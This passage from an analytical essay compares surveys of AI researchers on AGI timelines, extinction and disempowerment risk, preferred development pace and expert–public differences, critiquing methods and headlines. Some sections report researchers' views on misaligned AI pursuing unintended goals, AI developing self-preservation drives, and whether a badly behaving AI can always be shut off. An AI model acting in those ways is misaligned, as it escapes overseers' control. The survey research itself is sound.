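Early dates depend heavily on the respondents with the shortest timelines. In the example, the average reaches 10% after about three years, when Ana is at 19% and Ben at 2%. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but a minority with very short timelines could have produced much of that figure, so it doesn't mean that a typical researcher saw a 10% chance by then.

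Other defensible ways of combining the answers would give different dates. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and released his code so that anyone can try alternatives (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The choice of method matters less for trends, because the survey team has used nearly the same one in each wave.

### What a change of wording does

Randomly assigning respondents to receive either probabilities or periods also tests how the question format affects their forecasts. The HLMI forecasts mentioned earlier were 17 years for people who received probabilities and 34 for those who received periods. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The combined forecast in 2023 was 24 years.

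The 17-year gap between the two question formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. But the format doesn't explain the shift, because the team used both formats in both years. This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single date. Among respondents who were given probabilities, forecasts moved earlier by much more than chance would explain. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

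The second experiment produced a larger difference. The combined forecasts for HLMI (machines doing every task) and FAOL (machines doing every occupation) were 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who expects HLMI by 2047 should expect FAOL at about the same time.

The team does not know why, but it lists several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
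- People asked about FAOL had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious.
- They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may have been forecasting when employers would replace people, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

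Grace and colleagues categorized the answers about which job would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science and healthcare. AI researchers may understand the difficulties of such jobs better than those of nursing, or may find it hard to imagine being replaced by a machine.

Summaries should include both the HLMI and FAOL dates, but headlines usually give only the first. In its report on the 2022 wave, AI Impacts acknowledged that its own headline figure left out FAOL "biasedly". Definitions also get lost as others repeat the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the gap between the two dates to illustrate framing effects but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a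 much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, and it would make a long gap unsurprising.

Respondents' forecasts also changed less for single tasks than for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Respondents therefore didn't arrive at the new HLMI date by adding up faster progress on these tasks. The launch of ChatGPT between the two waves may have changed their general impression of the field more than their view of any one problem.

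### Four versions of the risk question

In 2023 the team asked about catastrophe in four ways. Every respondent received one randomly chosen question from the first three in the table, and almost everyone also received the fourth.

| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
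| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction, if it is built | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, and the first question covers all of them, including deliberate misuse. But answers to the second question were higher in both 2022 and 2023. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story can seem more probable than a general category that contains it. Respondents to the first question may have thought about loss of control only briefly or not at all.

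The fourth question required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean may have been lower because they had to consider the good outcomes at the same time. A reporter could take either 9% or 19.4% from the same survey and call it the average researcher's estimate of catastrophe.

The mean is far above the median in every row because a minority gave very high numbers. For the fourth question, one respondent in ten gave at least 25%. The median is the middle respondent's answer, while the mean reflects the whole group's worry, but neither measures how widely the answers vary.

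Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but concern about AI did not rise. Answers to the first two questions hardly changed, and the mean answer to the fourth fell from 14% to 9%.

People who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were more worried. Among those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. Thinking about the subject may cause worry, but worried people also think about it more. The median answers to the extinction questions were the same in industry and academia, and seniority made little difference to the fourth question.

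Of the same respondents, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 5%, because a researcher may think that the public fears the wrong things, or fears the right things for poor reasons. But it makes the survey harder to cite as a simple endorsement of public alarm.

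### The speed that researchers would prefer

The question on preferred pace from the 2023 wave offered five answers, and Grace and colleagues report the exact shares:

| Rate of global AI progress that would make respondents most optimistic | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About as many respondents wanted slower progress as faster, but those who wanted faster progress were more likely to want a big change. More than three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". Nearly 80% chose one of the three middle answers, wanting either no change or a modest one.

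The question included the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." This removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones. Amodei's plan to pace the frontier is meant to achieve that kind of coordination. The answers show what researchers would like if everyone slowed or accelerated together, so a person who chose "somewhat slower" might still oppose a law that bound only American companies.

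"Current speed" also meant the speed in October 2023, so researchers who were comfortable with it then might want a slowdown if AI has since accelerated, without any change in their values. Even then, 60% said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first.

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The team defined this research broadly, to include work on making AI systems easier to interpret, so respondents could support it without thinking that catastrophe is likely.

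### The 2023 forecasts three years later

The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They put the hardest task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, in 2050.

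The survey's milestone of an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem "without more input from humans" has very probably been reached, about 24 years before the survey's 50% date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, appeared in November 2026 and was found with AI. People may have been involved at many stages of that proof, but AI also solved other old problems within the same few weeks. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The milestone also depends on whether an AI could solve such a problem alone, not on whether a laboratory chose to keep people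 out of the work.

Other milestones are further along than respondents expected, though some are harder to judge:

- Building a payment website from scratch had a 50% chance by 2028. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. A payment site is a far smaller job, so this milestone has almost certainly fallen on time or early.
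- Respondents put publishable mathematical theorems 22 years away, in 2045. By late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *Quanta Magazine*. The milestone demands more than a contribution, since the AI must also choose the theorems and work alone, but 2045 now looks much too late.
- Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, had a better than even chance within ten years. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a different contest, for school pupils, but a close relative.
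- Finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software was among the last tasks that respondents expected within ten years. AI now finds such flaws in great numbers. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November 2026 that a review of Anthropic's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. The backlog shows that repairs are slow, not that AI can't write a patch.
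- Writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference, without human help, was 19 years away. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. A paper usually takes months, so this is only partial evidence.

One milestone reached early doesn't refute a forecast. If the chance of solving a famous open problem were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would mean about a 7% chance within three, and events that unlikely do happen. The forecasts for theorems, contests and open problems all depend on mathematical reasoning, so they would tend to fail together and don't count as independent errors. Even so, respondents clearly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Grace and colleagues noted that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20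 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

Experts in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute were divided over the same milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The 2023 respondents, who gave it an even chance by 2050, were closer to the second group.

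Moving every date in the survey 24 years earlier would be a mistake. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success during training. Installing the wiring in a house, which respondents expected in 2040, gives no such signal and also requires a robot. Researchers have not always been too cautious. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey that the team compared with later waves, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The fairest reading is that researchers' dates for particular achievements can be wrong by decades, and that recent errors in mathematics and software have mostly been dates that were too late.

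### Objections and replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected the outlook of people who fear an AI catastrophe. One question does require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built at some point, which a sceptic might not accept even for the sake of argument. AI Impacts has responded to similar criticism by noting that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. The question about HLMI also offered "extremely good" as an outcome. This is a fair defence against the charge of loaded questions, but the survey included three versions of a question specifically about extinction and gave no benefit of AI as much attention.

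The 2023 survey's funding raises a similar worry, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for it, both support work on reducing risks from AI. AI Impacts replies that much of the money it raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias for the funders' sake. Funders can also influence which questions a team finds interesting without anyone being dishonest. The better protection is that the team preregistered its 2023 analysis and published its questions and anonymised data.

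Dietterich's refusal is one example of a larger problem with nonresponse. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected nonresponse bias, because unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey.

The team has several pieces of evidence against a large selection effect. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no consistent difference in response. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have dominated the sample. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little also gave a median of 5%.

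This last check, removing the keenest respondents, shows that they did not produce the 5% median. It does not account for sceptics who never answered, and respondents who have barely thought about AI risk cannot stand in for people who have thought about it and consider it nonsense.

In 2024, the team ran an informal poll by giving people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Twelve replied, and two of them named effects that they feared from such research. One reason was that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of "systemic problems". The answers suggested that opinions explained about 10% of the refusals to respond, though Grace thinks this unlikely. Twelve replies from thousands of people are too few to settle the matter. If the 10% is right, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. Even if they all put the risk at zero, the median for the whole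 group would fall only to the present 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%. To pull the median down to the present 25th percentile, sceptics who did not respond would have to make up about a third of all invited authors.

Differences in who responds can also bias the results in the other direction. People in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier and gave a higher median risk, 10%. A sample with the right share of them would probably have been slightly more worried and expected HLMI sooner.

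Some critics doubt that respondents who answer "5%" mean a 5% chance. Few people have practice in judging tiny probabilities, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely might write a small whole number. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the questionnaire first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X".

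Grace replies that a person whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that higher answers would be hard to explain in the same way, since few people write 30% when they mean one in a thousand. She also notes that people who have thought more about the subject, and so have had more time to correct a careless guess, give higher numbers.

The reply about rounding is convincing only if respondents have a real estimate to round, and many may not. A person with only a vague sense of danger could answer 5% when given a percentage box and one in 100,000 when given the lightning example, because each suggests numbers of that size. The team already assigns wordings at random, so it could test this by giving some respondents the "1 in X" format. Until somebody does, the 5% is better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how likely they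 think it is.

The last problem is the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The team included it because a future in which people survive but lose all control over their lives would also, in its view, be the end of humanity as we know it. AI Impacts says it does not know how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes. It thinks literal extinction may have received only a small share, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The results therefore do not support a headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction". The Summit's attendees disagreed about what disempowerment included, and thousands of respondents who received no explanation of the word probably disagreed at least as much. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would remove the ambiguity, but the results would no longer be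 comparable with earlier waves.

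## Other surveys of AI researchers, and why their headlines differ

Some social scientists object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. Cian O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London (UCL) criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating its respondents as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. They think that asking for a number hides how uncertain researchers are and excludes people who think about risk in other terms. Their own survey was meant to find out what researchers value and worry about, and to compare the answers with the public's. It is the source of the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction.

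### How the UCL team built its list

The team collected 43,325 articles posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The articles had 165,226 different authors. The team randomly selected 99,516 of them, about 60%, and sent each an invitation and two reminders in June and July 2024. Unlike the Grace team, it offered no payment.

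This list is broader than a list of conference authors because it includes people who have had no papers accepted at leading conferences, scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. About 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 20% said "somewhat", and 32 people said "not at all".

Of the people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed only the 4,260 finished questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. This excluded 1,058 finished questionnaires, the 20% that AI Impacts criticised the team for leaving out. Research ethics gives a team little choice about this. People who overlooked the tick box probably have much the same opinions as those who noticed it, though people who deliberately withheld consent might not.

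Of the respondents who named a country, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and only 8% China. The questionnaire was in English and came from a London university, which may explain part of the imbalance. The mix of countries could affect the results, since researchers with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of risk in the Grace survey.

### Researchers and the British public

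The UCL team borrowed some questions from British opinion polls to compare researchers with the public. The two groups differed most over benefits. Among researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of the British public saw more risks than benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

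Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose false information, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction among researchers and worse customer service among the public. The public answered a year earlier and only in Britain, but the team found that the British researchers it surveyed did not differ much from the other researchers.

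Researchers and the public appear to disagree about AI training data mostly because more of the public had no opinion. About 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry said that companies should train AI models only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without the "don't knows", the public's share rises to about 49%, roughly the same as the academics'.

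Hope and worry often go together, as they did in the Grace survey. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who sorted people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, about 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public.

### Where the 3% comes from

In the UCL survey, 3,718 respondents answered the open question about their single greatest worry. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, but the results were unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

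The category "existential risk" contained 3.4% of the answers, or about 126 people. It ranked 16th, behind categories such as malicious use, misinformation, jobs, hype and bias.

Four other categories contained closely related answers: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The Grace question counts permanent and severe disempowerment as a catastrophe alongside extinction, so the "disempowerment" answers might well belong with the 3.4%. All five categories add up to 12%, but that overestimates how many people chiefly feared losing control of AI, since some answers are in two categories and others are about something milder. One person in the alignment category, for example, worried about high-stakes decisions made with AI that might not be "aligned with our interests", which could describe a bank's lending software. The true share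 is probably between 3% and 12%, depending on what one counts.

Some fears of catastrophe may also have been counted as answers about misuse. A researcher who most feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would naturally have written about bad actors. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, noted that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

The survey's misinformation results are the strongest reason not to read the 3% as the share of researchers who worry about extinction. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked, 77% ticked misinformation, but only about 9% named it when they had to name one thing. The 3% comes from the second question, so reading it as the share who worry about extinction would also imply that only 9% worry about misinformation, which is plainly false.

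The UCL researchers mostly described the 3% figure correctly, but it lost its qualification as it spread. The summary of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, lists 13 findings, none of them about existential risk. That autumn Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered her own title with "Our survey suggests not". In the article she wrote that 3% were *most* worried about such a threat, and that this "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group had written about control or alignment. In March 2026 the abstract of the team's paper gave 3% as the share who "prioritise" existential risks. A month later, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) omitted "most" from its headline.

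A person's main worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how often the person runs into it. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% might still name it as the main worry, because everyone would die.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the written answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. That fairly describes what most people wrote, but it fits less well with the finding that 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The questionnaire did not define AGI, so some may have had a fairly modest system in mind. Still, expectations do seem to affect worries. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who did not.

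### Both kinds of question in one survey

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online, asking the same group for both a probability and a greatest danger. The fullest account is a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Playtech does not say how Cybernews found them or how many it invited, and the number invited is needed to calculate a response rate.

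Alliancy's French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. When asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, however, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% misaligned AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend.

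These figures show that the same person can give both kinds of answer. "More than four in ten" of 103 people is at least 42, and only 21 people chose misaligned AI. So even if all 21 thought a catastrophe at least 10% likely, around 20 others did too and still named a different danger as the greatest. Some of them may have been thinking of a catastrophe caused by misuse, and the questions covered different periods, but the answers would still be consistent.

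The share of Cybernews respondents who chose misaligned AI (20.4%) is also far higher than the share of UCL answers about alignment and control (4.0%). Cybernews offered categories to choose from, whereas the UCL team asked an open-ended question. The surveys also reached different groups, and the Cybernews respondents answered after the Hugging Face break-in. There is no way to tell how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

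Alliancy also omits a qualification when it opens by reporting that nearly two thirds of the researchers think a major risk within five years is plausible. The question was about AI systems able to improve themselves, which about 26% thought already existed but 35% expected to take between three and 25 years. The figure combines the 30.4% who found the risk "very" plausible with the 33.3% who found it "somewhat" plausible, and someone who put the risk at 5% could reasonably have chosen "somewhat". Almost half of the sample, 48.5%, expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

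The forecasts need caution too. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. 23 respondents (22.3%) said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to achieve it. At least three people therefore said AGI exists without saying that current methods can produce it. They may have read one of the questions loosely or answered in a hurry.

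### Probabilities of different things

The word "catastrophe" can refer to very different events in different surveys. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announces a Delphi study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk and thought that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe if current trends continued.

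In this survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert could put the chance of such a loss from AI-enabled cyberattacks at 15% and still think human extinction almost impossible, so the result does not conflict with the 5% median. The researchers warn against combining the 18 probabilities into one, because the categories overlap. With reasonable and affordable precautions, the number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five, which may be the more useful finding for governments.

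The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a definition much closer to the Grace survey's. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

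That third group supports part of the UCL team's criticism. An average or a median includes only numbers, so people who think no number is justified are either left out or give a figure they don't believe. A questionnaire could offer "I don't think this can be estimated" as an answer and publish the share who choose it. But the same objection applies to the UCL question, which gave people no good way to say they had three equally serious worries.

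Headline writers sometimes treat a survey of opinion as a measurement of the danger. Scientific American's article on the Grace survey is titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but a survey can only exaggerate how worried researchers are, since it doesn't measure the risk. Small errors about who took part are also common. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* describes the same respondents as attendees of six conferences, but one of the six venues was a journal, and the respondents were authors who may not have attended any of the other five.

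### Two clusters of belief in Field's survey

Severin Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much about AI risks. He invited 1,090 people, including NeurIPS authors, about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts, and 111 (10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme under which he ran the survey.

He found two clusters among the answers to the nine statements he had drawn from Gates's interviews. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were more likely to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and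 thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These clusters group answers, and the respondents do not divide neatly into two camps. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can sensibly think a danger is real but smaller than those warning most loudly about it claim.

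Respondents to Field's survey who were more familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Field asked about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% (only three or four people) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were also somewhat less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity with the term explained only about 5% of the variation in answers.

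Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data fit this explanation but don't show cause, partly because worried people may read more. Safety researchers, who know the terms and chose to work on safety, could also account for much of the link between familiarity and worry. Field could have checked for this by comparing academics who know the terms with academics who don't.

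His survey did include an experiment that could have shown cause. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the text, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of what months of study might do.

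Intelligibberish reported that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, repeating a mistake in Field's abstract. In the results, 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and about 37% knew at least a little about it.

### Four questions about speed

The surveys differ just as much in how they ask about pace.

| Survey | What it asked | In favour of speed | In between | Against |
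|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Which rate of global AI progress would make you most optimistic | 38% faster | 27% current speed | 35% slower |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | 29% agree | About 31% neither | About 40% disagree |
| Field, published 2025 | When humanity should build AGI | 23% of academics and 36% of industry respondents: "as fast as possible" | No neutral answer | The rest, divided among three slower options |
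| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of the most advanced systems | Not reported | 25.5% keep the current pace | 39.2% slow down, 15.7% pause |

Field's four options were that we should never build AGI, build it "eventually, but not soon", build it "soon, but not as fast as possible", or develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible. The shares who chose the last option, 23% and 36%, are close to the 29% who agreed with the UCL statement. Yet 77% of the academics in Field's survey chose a slower option, while only about 40% of the UCL respondents disagreed with "as quickly as possible". Much of that difference must come from the format, because only the UCL question let people answer "neither".

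The 36% may represent only five people. Field's percentages of respondents by job fit a total of 86 answers, which would include 14 people from industry. The same percentages would give 18 if applied to all 111 respondents.

Few researchers name speed itself as their greatest worry. In the UCL survey, 1.6% of the written answers were about AI developing too rapidly, and 1.0% were about progress stalling. The four in ten who rejected the fastest possible development may have been thinking of other harms that speed could make worse, such as job losses or careless use.

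The figures in the last column (35% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 55% in 2026) don't establish that opposition to speed rose, because the surveys asked different questions. Grace and O'Donovan asked about AI in general, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems. A researcher who wanted faster progress in medical imaging but a pause in training the largest models would have counted as a supporter of speed in 2023 and an opponent in 2026. The UCL respondents also answered before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew points out. Opinion may well have hardened since then, especially after the events of the summer of 2026, but showing this would require asking similar people the same question.

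The Cybernews figure also led to different headlines. Playtech's title says almost 40% of researchers want a slowdown. Alliancy added the 15.7% who want a temporary pause and wrote that more than half want to ease off. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half favour "slowing or stopping" the development of frontier AI. If "stopping" refers to the 15.7%, it is the least accurate of these words, since Playtech and Alliancy both describe that option as a temporary suspension.

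The percentages match 102 answers, of which 40 were for slowing down, 16 for pausing and 26 for keeping the current pace. That leaves 20 people, a fifth of the sample, whose answers neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports. They may have wanted faster development or a permanent stop, or had no opinion. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the combined 55% for slowing down or pausing would be about ten points, so "more than half" would be uncertain.

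## The Pew Research Center survey: conference speakers and the public answer the same questions

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 American adults the same questions within three months. This was a cleaner comparison than the UCL team's, which used year-old polls of the British public. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found the experts far more hopeful. In the most quoted result, 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

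### How Pew found its experts

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew built its own from conferences. With help from outside advisers, it chose 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024 and collected the names of everyone who presented or published a paper at them. The conferences include NeurIPS and AAAI, which the Grace survey also uses, but not ICML or ICLR. Pew also included FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, along with meetings about AI in government and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Where a conference published no papers, Pew used its list of speakers.

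After removing people who seemed to live abroad, the team had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Respondents first had to confirm that their work or research relates to AI and that they live in the United States, but Pew did not test their knowledge. The screening questions excluded only 29 people.

The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August, drew very few responses. Pew waited for the university term to start, rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic, and tested a $25 gift card on a random half of another 400 people. It then offered the card to everyone and closed the survey on 31 October with a response rate of 12%. Unlike the Grace team's vague invitation, the new one may have appealed most to people with strong feelings about AI.

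The public sample came from Pew's standing panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Panel members answered between 12 and 18 August. Pew weights their answers, counting members of underrepresented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the adult population. It can't do the same for the experts, because no census records how many AI experts are women or work in industry.

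Pew warns that the expert figures represent only the people who responded. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the survey, the researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether they represent all AI experts. The report still gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the experts, although Pew wrote to everyone whose address it could find instead of drawing a random sample.

About 74% of the experts who answered were men, half were Asian, and two thirds worked at a college or university. Of these experts, 40% were students and 18% had spent less than five years on AI.

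### Large gaps over benefits, small ones over regulation

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| That effect will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
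| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The UCL survey produced a similar pattern.

Whether the experts or the public were more pessimistic about jobs depended on the occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer cashiers. About 62% of the experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and more experts also expected fewer lawyers. The public was more pessimistic about teachers, musicians and doctors. Large losses in several occupations need not reduce total employment if new jobs replace the old ones. Of the experts, 19% expected more jobs overall and 33% expected little difference.

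Pew asked whether respondents were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The agreement between experts and the public on this question needs careful reading because answers depend partly on what people expect the government to do. Someone who wants only light rules but expects none would choose "not far enough". More experts (28%) than members of the public (21%) were more concerned about the government going too far. About 16% of experts and 21% of the public were unsure, although one passage of Pew's report swaps these figures.

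About 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Both surveys took place before the November 2024 presidential election, which may have changed what people expect from regulators.

None of the questions was about how fast AI should develop. A person who worries that regulation will be too lax may be thinking of privacy or fake images and be content with the speed of AI research, so the 56% and 58% don't measure support for a slowdown.

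### Differences among the experts

In the expert sample, about 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Another 36% of the women expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 23% expected a mostly negative effect. More men than women also felt more excited than concerned (53% against 30%).

McClain and colleagues point out that these gaps are wider than among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. That is true in percentage points, but in both groups men were a little under twice as likely as women to give the positive answer. Only about 210 women answered the expert survey, but a gap of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance.

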